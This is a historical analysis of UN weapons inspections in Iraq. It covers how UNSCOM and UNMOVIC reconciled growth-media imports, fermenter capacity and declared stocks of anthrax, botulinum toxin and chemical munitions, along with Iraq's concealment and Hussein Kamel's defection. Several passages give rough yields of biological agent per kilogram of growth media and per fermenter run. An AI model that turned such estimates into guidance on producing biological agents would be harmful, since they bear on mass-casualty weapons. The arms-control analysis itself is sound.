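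Iraq eventually explained how the story had come about. According to the United Nations report of January 1999, Kimadia, the state company for medical supplies, had drawn up papers that recorded the media as sent to areas with riots, chosen because nobody could trace it there.

UNSCOM also asked the governments of supplier countries for information and learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which were inconsistent with a one-off mistake. A foreign supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order strains of anthrax suited to weapons, which Iraq flatly denied. UNSCOM later confirmed the four largest media orders Iraq declared, but it also knew of more than 600 kg that Iraq had left out. Some of this had arrived before May 1988, although Iraq said that a lack of media had kept one of its plants idle from April to July that year. Iraq replied that UNSCOM must be confusing these orders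 with purchases for a forensic laboratory.

People outside UNSCOM could check little of this. When a British MP asked in April 1995 which Western companies had sold Iraq the materials, the government replied that it did not comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies (Hansard, 1995).

### The conclusion and the admissions

In its April 1995 report, UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items and used part of them to produce agents for biological weapons, but it did not estimate how much. Iraq then admitted only one military effort, a research group of ten people, which could not have needed tonnes of media.

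UNSCOM (1995) reported in June that Iraq had refused in late May to discuss the biological question with its specialists. Iraq had offered to address it once UNSCOM and the IAEA confirmed that the other weapons issues were settled. Iraq found the June report encouraging enough to proceed, and on 1 July 1995 its officials gave a short oral presentation. They admitted an offensive biological programme that had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting any agent into weapons.

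That denial lasted until 17 August, ten days after Hussein Kamel left for Jordan. Iraq then withdrew the written declaration it had submitted on 4 August and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. According to the October edition of UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq declared at least 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that causes paralysis, and 8,500 litres of anthrax. It also declared 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a fungal poison. Within days UNSCOM had a large collection of documents on all the banned programmes.

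Inspectors had therefore learned from the growth media that Iraq had produced biological agents, but not that it had filled weapons with them, because an order for media doesn't show what happens to the agent afterwards.

### An account that balanced too well

Iraq now had to account for the missing 17 tonnes of growth media as raw material instead of riot damage. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq, when drafting its declaration in July 1995, had adjusted its figures for agent and media to match each other. The September 1997 version had much the same weakness. Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated its media use from the amount of agent it said it had made, plus an allowance for failed batches. It had one document to support the amount of agent, Al Hakam's annual report for 1990, and had extrapolated the earlier years from that.

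The United Nations report gives Iraq's figures for the four main media. In kilograms, two of them and the total for all four were:

| | Yeast extract | Peptone | All four media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 7,070 | 1,500 | 32,160 |
| Used to make agents | 1,964 | 45 | 13,213 |
| Lost or wasted | 15 | 705 | 923 |
| Left in 1991 | 5,090 | 750 | 18,023 |
| **Missing, by Iraq's account** | **1** | **0** | **1** |
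| **Missing, by UNSCOM's minimum estimate** | **520** | **1,100** | **2,160** |

Estimates of consumption, spoilage and theft do not normally account for every kilogram. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had chosen the figure of 705 kg for lost peptone to bring the balance to zero. Iraq said that most of it had disappeared from a school about 30 km from Al Hakam, where staff had moved equipment and media during the war. By Iraq's account, somebody had broken in, Iraq had not investigated, and nobody could recall the amounts or types. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any media.

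Until July 1998, Kimadia's papers seemed to offer a better way to measure how much growth media the weapons programme had consumed. Iraq said that it had transferred the remaining media in June 1991 to Kimadia, whose papers concealed the programme's consumption. The shortfall in those papers should therefore have equalled the amount used. That month, however, Iraq said that some media had stayed at Al Hakam in quantities nobody had recorded, which made the papers much less useful as a check.

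UNSCOM calculated its own minimum from all the imports it knew of, using the amount inspectors had seen destroyed instead of Iraq's figure for leftover stock. It refused to subtract the peptone that had allegedly been stolen, which accounts for about 700 of the 1,100 kg.

Even the amount destroyed under supervision was uncertain. Inspectors supervised the disposal of 22 tonnes of media in 1996, but Iraq had already opened most of the yeast extract and peptone containers, and some had wrong or duplicate labels. Depending on how they read the labels, the inspectors had seen between 200 and 470 kg of peptone destroyed, while Iraq's account implied 625 kg. Destroyed powder is harder to account for than destroyed missiles, because a witness also needs to know what is in each drum.

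### From kilograms to litres

UNSCOM then estimated how much agent the missing media could have made. The critical ingredient for anthrax was yeast extract, and Iraq declared that it had used 185 kg to make 8,445 litres. At a slightly higher yield, the missing 520 kg would have been enough for another 26,000 litres, about three times the declared amount. The missing peptone would have been enough for 5,500 litres of *Clostridium perfringens*, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, of which Iraq had declared only 340 litres. The missing casein, the main medium for botulinum toxin, would have been enough for only another 1,200 litres, about 6 per cent of the declared amount.

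A second calculation started from the fermenters, the tanks in which the bacteria grow. Iraq had moved nine large ones from a veterinary laboratory to Al Hakam in 1988, along with a smaller one from another plant, and in late 1990 it took over six more at a vaccine factory at Daura. The maximum volume is the capacity of the tanks multiplied by the number of batches they could have run and the yield of each batch. UNMOVIC later reported that UNSCOM had used this method to estimate that Iraq could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres of anthrax in total.

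Production stops when either the media or the tank time runs out, so the lower of the two results is the limit. These were the main figures, in litres:

| | Botulinum toxin | Anthrax | *C. perfringens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by Iraq | 19,180 | 8,445 | 340 |
| Possible extra from missing media (UNSCOM) | 3,000–11,000 | 6,000–16,000 | up to 5,600 |
| Possible extra from spare fermenter time (UNMOVIC) | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

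The table's estimate of 6,000 to 16,000 litres of extra anthrax comes from UNMOVIC's summary of UNSCOM's work. Adding it to the declared amount gives a total of about 15,000 to 25,000 litres, mostly below the range UNSCOM got from the fermenters. UNSCOM's own final report puts the extra anthrax at 26,000 litres, far above the table's range. The difference may be because the 26,000 figure assumes that all the missing yeast extract went into anthrax and that nothing else ran short.

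### What moves the result

The count of yeast extract is the biggest source of error in the anthrax estimate. Iraq said it had used 185 kg for all its anthrax, less than 3 per cent of the yeast extract it had acquired. A 3 per cent error in the count, which would hardly matter in most stock-taking, could therefore hide enough yeast extract to make the same amount of anthrax again.

The actual errors were larger. Iraq declared that 5,090 kg of yeast extract was left over in 1991, but other figures it gave added up to 5,807 kg. The 717 kg difference is more than the total UNSCOM listed as missing. At UNSCOM's conversion rate, it would make about 36,000 litres of anthrax, over four times what Iraq declared.

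The fermenter calculation depends most on how long the tanks ran. Iraq explained its low output by saying that the tanks had stood idle for long periods because they lacked spare parts or needed an overhaul. UNSCOM had evidence that spare parts were available. It also doubted that the tanks had stood idle in the second half of 1990, when Hussein Kamel was said to have ordered maximum production. But Iraq produced no operating logs, and without them an inspector can assume almost any number of working days between Iraq's figure and the total number of days in the period.

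The result also depends on which agent the missing media went into. UNSCOM assigned the peptone to *C. perfringens* because the Iraqi programme seemed to have used peptone only for that agent. After the invasion, a source told the Iraq Survey Group that the "lost" peptone had gone into undeclared anthrax. The investigators tried repeatedly to confirm this and could not.

Iraq declared its agents in concentrated form. UNSCOM recorded the botulinum toxin as concentrated ten to twenty times, so the 19,180 litres could represent amounts of original culture that differed by a factor of two.

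### How UNMOVIC redid the anthrax estimate

The import figure was in dispute again after inspectors returned in November 2002. Iraq's new declaration left out about 650 kg of media that it had listed in 1999, and the pages had been renumbered. The inspectors thought the omission looked deliberate and said the missing media could produce about 5,000 litres of anthrax, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the Iraq war. In February 2003 Iraq acknowledged the import and said it had counted the 650 kg among its losses.

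In its March 2003 working document, UNMOVIC took a narrower approach than UNSCOM. It accepted the fermenter use described in Iraq's annual reports for 1988 and 1990, which it considered reliable. That left 1989 and the first two weeks of January 1991, for which it had no records. Iraq said it had made no anthrax in 1991, but UNMOVIC calculated that the tanks at Al Hakam and Daura could have produced about 7,000 litres in those two weeks.

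UNMOVIC then checked the 7,000-litre figure against the growth media. Producing that much would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, which UNMOVIC considered well within the margin of error. It was also less than the 167 kg that Iraq by then declared lost or stolen. In UNSCOM's table four years earlier, Iraq had put the loss of yeast extract at 15 kg.

The same check gave the opposite result for botulinum toxin. The tanks could have made another 7,000 litres, but too little of the right growth media was missing to make that much. UNMOVIC thought it unlikely that Iraq had made a large undeclared quantity, and that any toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active.

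UNMOVIC had other reasons to suspect that Iraq had made more anthrax than it had declared. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax in two fermenters and a storage tank at Daura, where Iraq said it had produced only botulinum toxin. An Iraqi scientist said the fermenters there had been running in early January 1991. Iraq had also planned to fit twelve aircraft tanks for spraying, which UNMOVIC believed were meant for anthrax. Filling the tanks would have taken more than 24,000 litres, and Iraq had only about 3,400 left after filling its bombs and warheads. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq's total stock of agent during the war was 7,000 litres larger than declared. It called this information credible but did not name the source.

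The last figure is close to the fermenter estimate, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 7,000 litres assumes the fermenters ran at full capacity, which real production rarely reaches. The traces at Daura are better evidence because they contradict a specific Iraqi statement, though they don't show how much agent Iraq made.

Adding 7,000 litres to the 3,400 that Iraq admitted having in bulk gives roughly 10,000 litres, the amount UNMOVIC presumed Iraq had not destroyed and might still have. UNMOVIC also decided to stop pursuing the yeast extract. The total media account balanced to within a few per cent, but inspectors had destroyed about 1,400 kg of media that they could not identify, and more questions were unlikely to make the yeast extract figure more precise.

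### Why this is only a limit

These calculations give the most that Iraq could have produced from a given input. It may have produced less, because media and tank time can be lost or used for other things. Batches fail and powder spoils. Laboratories use media for research, and Iraq also made about 900 litres of a harmless bacterium to stand in for anthrax in tests. If it made more of that bacterium than it declared, it had less media and tank time for weapons. So a missing kilogram of yeast extract could have gone into 50 litres of undeclared anthrax, or into none.

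The limits for different agents cannot simply be added together either. UNMOVIC noted that its fermenter estimates were partly interchangeable, because a tank making botulinum toxin one week cannot also make anthrax that week.

A calculation like this gives an upper limit only if the inspectors know about all the inputs. UNSCOM called its figure of 2,160 kg of missing media a minimum, because Iraq might have bought media that nobody had traced. The litres UNSCOM derived from that figure were therefore the most Iraq could have made from the media known to be missing, and Iraq could have made more if it had also bought untraced media.

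### Why UNSCOM drew up no biological balance

UNSCOM wrote in the United Nations report that it could not present a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side". For the imported missiles, one side of the account was a supplier's list of 819 missiles. The nearest equivalent for biological agents was the list of growth media imports, which UNSCOM called the only fixed point in the media account. Iraq had understated those imports by at least 600 kg.

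A biological account also has more stages. Media become agent, agent goes into bombs and warheads, and the bombs and warheads are used, destroyed or kept. Each stage starts from the previous stage's result, so an error in the estimate of media carries through to the estimate of weapons. At a review in July 1998, international experts could not verify any entry at any stage.

Iraq's changing figures for filled weapons show how little inspectors could verify. Iraq first declared 166 filled bombs, 16 of them with aflatoxin. It then produced a diary that mentioned the destruction of 157 bombs, and lowered its aflatoxin figure from 16 to seven, which exactly accounted for the difference of nine. It had also declared that five missile warheads contained anthrax and 16 contained botulinum toxin, but laboratories found traces of anthrax on the remains of at least seven. In July 1998 an Iraqi official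 suggested that 16 had contained anthrax and five botulinum toxin. At Iraq's own figure of 145 litres per warhead, this meant about 1,600 litres more anthrax and 1,600 litres less botulinum toxin in the warheads, yet Iraq insisted that its totals for both agents were still correct.

Iraq's account of the destruction was no better. Iraq said that the order was oral, and nobody could remember the date. It declared that it had treated the leftover agent to make it harmless and dumped it at Al Hakam. Samples from the dump contained live anthrax spores, which the treatment Iraq described should have killed. Iraq suggested that the spores came from the local soil or from waste that workers had dumped in earlier years. UNSCOM rejected the first explanation and pointed out that the second, if true, would make the destruction impossible to verify, because spores at the site could have come from ordinary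 production waste.

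## 1995 to 1998: concealment and the investigation of it

UNSCOM had reason to distrust explanations like these because for four years it had accepted similar ones about missiles and chemical weapons. In June 1995 it told the Security Council that Iraq no longer had the "essential elements" of either capability, and that the remaining uncertainties did not look like an effort to hide weapons. It also accepted that nobody would ever verify every item, given Iraq's wars and the secret destruction. In October UNSCOM told the Council that Iraq had misled the commission, which had to revise some of its assessments. Iraq's delegation still quoted the June assessment to members of the Council in 1998 (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*).

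### The defection and the chicken farm

In the summer of 1995 Iraq was trying to force an end to sanctions. Saddam Hussein threatened in July to stop cooperating, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 5 August Tariq Aziz asked Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, to pass the ultimatum to the Council. Two days later Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum.

On 13 August Ekeus received a letter from General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, inviting him back to Baghdad. Rashid wrote that Kamel had hidden important information by ordering technicians not to disclose it to the inspectors and not to tell Aziz or Rashid about the order. Aziz dropped the deadline the next day. Iraq presumably expected Kamel to talk and wanted to give its own account first.

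While Ekeus was in Baghdad from 17 to 20 August, Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and built missile engines. On the last day he complained publicly that Iraq had not handed over any documents. Shortly afterwards, Rashid asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found boxes holding well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes and banned missile parts. UNSCOM said that most of the pages concerned the nuclear programme.

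Iraq had maintained that it destroyed all such papers in 1991. It now said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told factory directors to pack their most important documents, which the directors took to mean those on production technology. Security officers had collected the boxes without giving receipts.

UNSCOM doubted that it had received everything. The boxes held nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialisation Commission or from the defence ministry. Aerial photographs showed that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before Ekeus arrived. The farm's manager told inspectors that officers of the Special Security Organisation, one of the regime's main security agencies, had taken over the farm about ten days earlier, after Kamel had fled. So even if Kamel had hidden the papers, other people could have chosen which ones the inspectors would see.

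### A false entry that balanced

The new information undermined UNSCOM's missile account. In 1992 Iraq had declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles. In October 1995 UNSCOM reported that the true figure was 83. Later that year Iraq gave the figure as 85 in an inventory, and UNSCOM used that number from then on. UNSCOM believed that Iraq had inflated the original figure to cover undeclared missile tests and its work on building its own missiles.

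This lie would not have shown up in the material balance. If a state fires six missiles in secret tests and lists them as destroyed, it overstates the number destroyed by six and understates the number fired by six, so the number that should remain is still correct. At least in this entry, Iraq's false declaration did not conceal any remaining missiles.

UNSCOM concluded that it had relied too much on Iraq's word. The United Nations report of January 1999 says that the earlier favourable conclusions generally rested on "accepting Iraq's declarations at face value". After August 1995 UNSCOM looked for physical remains or documents to support each important claim, and it set out to verify the secret destruction thoroughly. This decision led to the excavations and the laboratory work on missile engines.

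### What Kamel told the inspectors

On the evening of 22 August, Ekeus met Kamel in Amman for about three hours. Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took the notes, and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA accompanied Ekeus. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel told them, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he himself had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons.

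He also said that Iraq had kept the means to start again. It still had missile blueprints, and the Special Guards were hiding two Russian launchers, one complete and one in pieces. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel said that keeping them was the first step towards resuming production.

Kamel turned out to be largely right about the weapons, but the inspectors had good reasons not to rely on him. He first said that Iraq destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, but when Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces, he said it had happened before they came. He did not remember Iraq resuming chemical weapons production before the Gulf War, except perhaps on a minimal scale, and was unsure whether it had flight-tested chemical warheads. Within weeks Iraq admitted to three such tests. Some of his answers only confirmed what the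 questioner had suggested. When he said that there had been "very few" biological missile warheads, Ekeus offered the number 25, which Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel agreed.

He also had a personal stake in how the story was told, because he had run the weapons factories and Baghdad was blaming him for the concealment. He dismissed that accusation as a joke, along with the claim that the documents had been hidden on his farm.

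The inspectors could check what Kamel said about hidden equipment more easily than what he said about destroyed weapons. During the meeting he sent for a Major Izzadine al-Majid, who said that two missile moulds had been hidden at his farm until 1992. UNSCOM later established that the major, an officer of the Special Republican Guard, had received missile production equipment and components in July 1991 and hidden them at a villa in Abu Ghraib until the following March. Kamel said the weapons were gone but gave the inspectors no papers, places or dates to follow up.

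Even Kamel's statement about the launchers is doubtful. By August 1997 UNSCOM had identified remains of all ten imported combat launchers and had supervised the destruction of the only imported training launcher. Either Kamel was wrong or Iraq destroyed the last two after he fled, and the remains do not show which. Ekeus hoped to question him again, but Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed there.

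UNSCOM's October 1995 report describes the meeting in two sentences and calls the information useful. In the months before the 2003 invasion, President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited Kamel to make the case against Iraq. According to Democracy Now!, *Newsweek* then obtained the interview record and disclosed that he had said the weapons had been destroyed.

### The farmer and the hiding places

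Iraq kept giving false accounts after August 1995, and until February 1998 these still relied on remains of ordinary warheads that it had planted in 1992. The 1998 UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes how evidence from one pit at Nibai, which inspectors called P3, disproved the story. Iraq had not listed P3 as a place where it destroyed special warheads, but in August 1997 inspectors found pieces of some there. Iraq said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. Six months later it admitted that P3 was a separate destruction site. In March 1998 it said that it had destroyed ten chemical warheads there, but the inspectors had found remains of 15 special warheads and thought they were most probably biological.

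Iraq had declared that it destroyed 15 biological warheads together in July 1991. After consulting international experts, UNSCOM concluded from the remains that Iraq had not destroyed them all at the same time, and so must have kept some past the declared date. UNSCOM added that if Iraq had kept warheads, it might also have kept missiles to carry them. But the evidence did not show how long Iraq had kept the warheads. Iraq destroyed some of its missiles and launchers as late as October 1991, and it may have destroyed the remaining warheads that late too.

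Inspectors also asked where Iraq had hidden the warheads before destroying them. They compared its answers with aerial photographs from that summer:

| Hiding place | Iraq's account in 1997 | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fallujah | Ten chemical warheads dug up and taken to Nibai on 10 July | No sign of digging on 11 July |
| Tigris Canal | 15 biological warheads left on 7 July | Warheads left about ten days earlier |
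| Taji | 30 conventional warheads dug up and destroyed by 17 July | Digging continued after 12 August |

Some of these errors could be honest mistakes. Iraqi officials were recalling events from six years earlier, mostly without records, and could easily have been wrong by ten days. The Fallujah error is harder to explain this way, because the photograph contradicts the place as well as the date. Taji matters most for the material balance, because the photographs suggest that something was still in the ground a month after Iraq said the destruction had ended.

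The two sides agreed on some steps to clear up the discrepancies, but Iraq ended the joint work on 30 July 1998, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's Iraq Inquiry. In December Iraq named new pits, which UNSCOM could not confirm either. UNSCOM never learned the true hiding places of at least half of the 45 special warheads, although it had recovered the remains of nearly all of them. The remains are better evidence about those warheads than the hiding places would have been, so the hiding places mattered mainly because other items might have been stored there too.

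Iraq's accounts of diverted components had similar problems. It had told inspectors that ten lorry-loads of engine parts went to Al Alam in July 1991, but photographs showed more than 100 vehicles at this remote site. Iraq never explained the others and said it had no records of vehicle movements. It had also declared that critical tools and materials from the Badr-2000, a solid-fuel missile project, were destroyed, but in 1996 it admitted burying them. In July 1998 it conceded that it had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of its engine components.

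### The J-1 missile

In about August 1991, while it was still secretly destroying its old missiles, Iraq began to develop a new one, the J-1. It was a surface-to-surface missile based on the Volga, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile also known as the SA-2. Iraq hid the project inside its work on the Ababil-100, a missile it had declared as staying within the permitted range of 150 km. It used the same factories for both and removed J-1 components before inspectors visited.

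Iraq tested the J-1 in six flights between January and April 1993 and said that it abandoned the project in May. It told UNSCOM about the J-1 only in late 1995, and said Kamel was responsible for both the project and its secrecy. Iraq said that the longest flight covered 134 km and that it had never intended to exceed the 150 km limit. UNSCOM had no independent measurements, but calculated that the design could have exceeded it.

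If Iraq was telling the truth about the J-1's range, it had spent two years hiding a missile that it could have declared. It probably hid the J-1 because it knew inspectors would question the design, which had much in common with a version of the same anti-aircraft missile that Iraq had modified before the war to reach a declared 300 or 500 km. Either way, the J-1 shows that Iraq was hiding more than weapons left over from the war.

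### Investigating the people who hid things

UNSCOM could excavate wreckage, but it needed other methods to find orders to hide something. After August 1995 it began to investigate the concealment itself, and in June 1996 it created a section for this work. The analysts identified the tasks that concealment required, then asked which Iraqi organisations could carry them out.

- **Technical advice:** the Military Industrialisation Commission, whose involvement Iraq acknowledged.
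- **Secret purchases abroad:** the General Intelligence Service, which had set up front companies in the 1980s.
- **Transport and storage:** the Special Republican Guard, whose vehicles appeared in 1991 photographs of nuclear equipment on the move.
- **Overall direction:** the Special Security Organisation, whose officers had taken over the chicken farm.

In November 1995, three months after Iraq had promised full cooperation, officials in Jordan intercepted a shipment of gyroscopes for long-range missiles on its way to Iraq. Iraq first denied any part in the purchase, then said in December that a middleman had bought items Iraq had never ordered. UNSCOM considered the case direct evidence that Iraq's intelligence service was involved.

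The best evidence of how concealment worked is a report from the chicken farm. It described how staff at Al-Atheer, a centre for developing nuclear weapons, had followed instructions from April 1991. The instructions were to remove evidence and documents, alter the buildings, invent cover stories and rehearse for the inspectors' arrival. Iraqis wrote the report at the time for their own use, so it is more reliable than anything they later told UNSCOM. But it describes 1991, and Iraq said that all such activity had ended by 1995.

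UNSCOM looked for evidence of more recent concealment by interviewing participants and making surprise visits to the security organisations. Iraq refused inspectors entry to several sites in March 1996, and long standoffs followed in June and July. During the June standoffs, high-altitude U-2 aircraft photographed vehicles moving at security sites next to presidential areas. When inspectors got in, they regularly found empty rooms, missing files and wiped computers.

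On 22 June 1996 Iraq and UNSCOM agreed on a joint programme of work that included investigating concealment. The text covered measures taken in 1991 and those "used by certain individuals" to retain items until August 1995. This wording suited Iraq's position that Kamel and a few others had been responsible and that the concealment had ended when he left. UNSCOM wanted to know what was happening at the time of the talks, but Iraq would discuss that only if UNSCOM first proved that concealment was continuing.

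UNSCOM did not expect to find weapons this way, since it acknowledged that Iraq would ultimately block an inspection rather than let inspectors find anything banned. The inspectors could therefore show that Iraq was obstructing them, but rarely what Iraq was protecting. A lorry leaving a guard barracks, for example, might have been carrying missile parts, technical papers or files on the president's security.

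### Presidential sites and foreign intelligence

In September 1997 inspectors obtained a Special Security Organisation document on biological materials with both civilian and military uses. When they tried to follow up at one of the organisation's sites in a presidential area, Iraq kept them out. In January 1998 Iraq stopped another inspection into concealment after one day. The United States threatened air strikes and massed forces in the Gulf. In February the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and agreed on special procedures under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to presidential sites.

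Inspectors then searched the sites for traces of nerve agent and anthrax. They took samples of soil, air and water, wiped surfaces inside the buildings and surveyed the ground with radar. In June Al-Saadi said Iraq had not received the results and expected them to be negative. UNSCOM later questioned whether special procedures had any place in a credible monitoring system. In July, during a further confrontation at air force headquarters, Iraq took back a document on the use of chemical munitions that an inspector had found.

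Al-Saadi also complained that the concealment section had pursued every lead from foreign intelligence services and found nothing. He said IAEA teams had searched farms, a church and a monastery near Baghdad for nuclear material, against their better judgement, because the section had passed on a tip.

UNSCOM answered that the Security Council had required governments to supply information, and that it assessed this information against what it already knew. It wrote in the United Nations report that it could not have understood the banned programmes as well as it did without this information. This is a fair defence of using outside information, even though a tip about a monastery was wrong, because the count of imported missiles depended on data from the supplier.

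But the defence covers only information that governments gave to UNSCOM, not what they might learn from the inspections. Governments provided most of UNSCOM's staff and paid their salaries, and some also supplied aircraft and analysed samples. While the United States was threatening to bomb Iraq, inspectors were studying the Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to listen to the communications of Iraqi security agencies.

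UNSCOM had conceded that the friction over such inspections was "in some ways understandable". Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out of its security headquarters even if it had no weapons there, which limits what one can conclude from the obstruction.

### Iraq's objection

Iraqi officials complained to Council members on 2 June 1998 mainly that suspicion had replaced evidence. Foreign minister Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf said that the "theory of concealment" now governed UNSCOM's work and that its physical results did not matter. According to Al-Saadi, a paper by the concealment section had claimed that Iraq was hiding up to 25 operational missiles, one or two launchers, and two nuclear devices that lacked only their cores. Inspectors had found none of these, and the counts of engines and launchers had since fallen close to zero.

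This objection is strong for the imported missiles. UNSCOM's commissioners had accepted 817 of the 819 as accounted for. If Iraq had still been hiding 25, its launch records would have had to contain false entries for most of them, including some that outside sources should have contradicted. The objection is much weaker for other weapons, because inspectors had no comparable physical results on the biological programme for a theory to override, and Iraq had planted some of the evidence on special warheads.

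Al-Sahaf and colleagues also objected that UNSCOM kept adding to its demands. On missiles, it had moved from engines and launchers to warheads, then to propellant and production tools. On chemical weapons, it had named seven open issues in February 1997. By Iraq's count five were settled, but UNSCOM had then added two more. UNSCOM refused to commit to a final list, arguing that Iraq might satisfy the list and hold back anything the inspectors did not know about.

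Both sides had a point. In 1991 Iraq had done much what UNSCOM feared, giving up some of its weapons and hiding the rest. But with an open-ended list, Iraq could not know what would be enough, so it had less reason to make damaging admissions. That June UNSCOM drew up a list of priority issues, but warned that settling them all would not amount to a full account.

### What the lies were hiding

By 1998 Iraq had admitted to so many deceptions that it was natural to suspect a hidden arsenal. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998) conceded that nobody could calculate exactly what Iraq still had, because Iraq had never accurately reported what it started with. It nevertheless made estimates from Iraqi documents and defectors' reports. It also reported that, according to detailed information UNSCOM had received, Iraq was hiding every component of several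 nuclear weapons except the fissile core.

Proof that a government has lied is a good reason to stop relying on its figures, which matters a great deal for a material balance because many entries may have no other support. But such proof doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low. Iraq had overstated its count of destroyed missiles to hide tests and engine work, and had planted warhead remains to hide that some warheads had been biological. It had also dug up and melted engine parts to keep inspectors from seeing how far its engineers had got. In each case Iraq was hiding what it had done or learned, so the lies can be explained without assuming that any weapons survived.

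Iraq told other lies to hide things it still had. It kept launchers for about three months after it claimed to have destroyed them, missile tools until 1992 and gyroscopes until 1995. These cases show that Iraq was willing to keep banned items, so it was reasonable to go on looking. They are weaker evidence that it still had missiles or anthrax in 1998, because a few gyroscopes are much easier to hide than a missile force, which needs crews, fuel and launchers.

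On 19 June 1995 Saddam Hussein told a meeting of party members that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the summary in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). He may have been lying to them, but he had less reason to deceive his party than to deceive the UN. At the time his government was still falsely telling inspectors that it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted to the programme twelve days later.

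## 1998: the chemical weapons account and the VX dispute

In June 1995 UNSCOM was close to accepting Iraq's account of its chemical weapons. Iraq later complained, in *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations*, that the inspectors had reopened a closed file for political reasons. By 1998 UNSCOM again had a reasonable idea of what had happened to most of the chemical munitions Iraq had declared. That summer, laboratory results on missile warheads and then an air force document gave it new reasons to doubt Iraq's declarations.

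### 127,941 munitions

Iraq declared that over the life of the programme it had acquired more than 200,000 "special" munitions, meaning bombs, shells, rockets and missile warheads intended for chemical or biological agents. It said it had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled ones between 1982 and 1988, and that it had 127,941 in January 1991, most of them empty. An annex to UNSCOM's last full report, UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, compares Iraq's account of these with what inspectors could confirm:

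| Fate, by Iraq's account | Declared | Of which filled | UNSCOM's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the Gulf War | 56,281 | 22,263 | 40,048 destroyed under supervision; about 16,000 accounted for in other ways |
| Destroyed in the Gulf War | 41,998 | 5,498 | About 34,000 accepted; 2,000 empty ones uncertain; 550 filled ones missing |
| Secretly destroyed, 1991 | 29,662 | 854 | 13,660 accepted; 15,900 empty and about 100 filled ones not accounted for |
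| **Total** | **127,941** | **28,615** | |

UNSCOM had a high degree of confidence in the first line, "a certain degree" in the second and "a lesser degree" in the third. Even in the first line, the inspectors' counts differed from Iraq's declarations. They counted 7,305 empty rockets, compared with 6,880 declared, and 12,792 mustard shells, compared with 13,000 declared. UNSCOM attributed the differences to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons.

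The findings in the second line add up to about 5,450 fewer munitions than Iraq declared. Leaving out the 550 missing munitions, the line includes about that many filled ones, and inspectors had found remains of most of them. The 34,000 therefore probably covers only empty rockets. Iraq said bombing had destroyed 36,500 empty rockets. Inspectors saw the wrecked hangars and evidence of many rockets but could not count them. The 36,500 came from an Iraqi document that listed that many rockets as stored there.

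Iraq's *Factual Report* gives a total of 91,420 munitions for January 1991, which is 36,521 fewer than UNSCOM's total. It lists only 1,000 empty munitions as destroyed in the war, so Iraq had apparently left out the 36,500 rockets. Leaving them out lowers the stock and the losses equally, so checking whether the account balances cannot test the 36,500 figure.

### Melted rockets and converted shells

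The 15,900 empty munitions Iraq said it had melted were 15,000 rockets, 600 ordinary-pattern bombs and 308 R-400s, a bomb Iraq developed in 1990. Iraq showed inspectors ingots for the rockets and the 600 bombs but nothing for the R-400s. UNSCOM considered the ingots inadequate for verification.

UNSCOM was more easily satisfied about 15,616 empty artillery shells that Iraq said it had converted to conventional use. Iraq supplied documents in 1998, and inspectors located 1,779 of the shells, about 11 per cent. UNSCOM accepted the rest, nearly 14,000 shells, without seeing them. This was reasonable, because inspectors could recognise a converted shell and compare it with the paperwork, whereas they could not sample 15,000 melted rockets.

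Missing empty munitions were a fairly small worry. UNMOVIC noted in its March 2003 working document that in 1998 Iraq still had large stocks of conventional rockets and shells similar to those it had modified for chemical use, and factories able to modify more. Even if Iraq had secretly kept all 15,000 rockets, they would have added little to what it could make from weapons it was allowed to have.

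The roughly 100 missing filled munitions were more serious, because Iraq said they had contained biological agents. Iraq listed 157 biological bombs, all R-400s, and inspectors had found the remains of up to 60. UNSCOM asked for records of the R-400's parachute tail sections to set an upper limit on how many R-400s of all kinds Iraq could have built. The reasoning was the same as for the imported rings in missile warheads, and it had a similar weakness. UNMOVIC later judged that Iraq probably had suitable tails in its stocks of conventional bombs.

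### The 550 mustard shells

Iraq said that shortly after the Gulf War it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard. According to the *Factual Report*, the figure came from comparing a December 1990 inventory, which listed 13,500 shells, with a count. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of 12,924, including 132 damaged by bombing, and another 16 had turned up, which left 560 unaccounted for. Nobody had recorded the loss of any shells at the time it supposedly happened.

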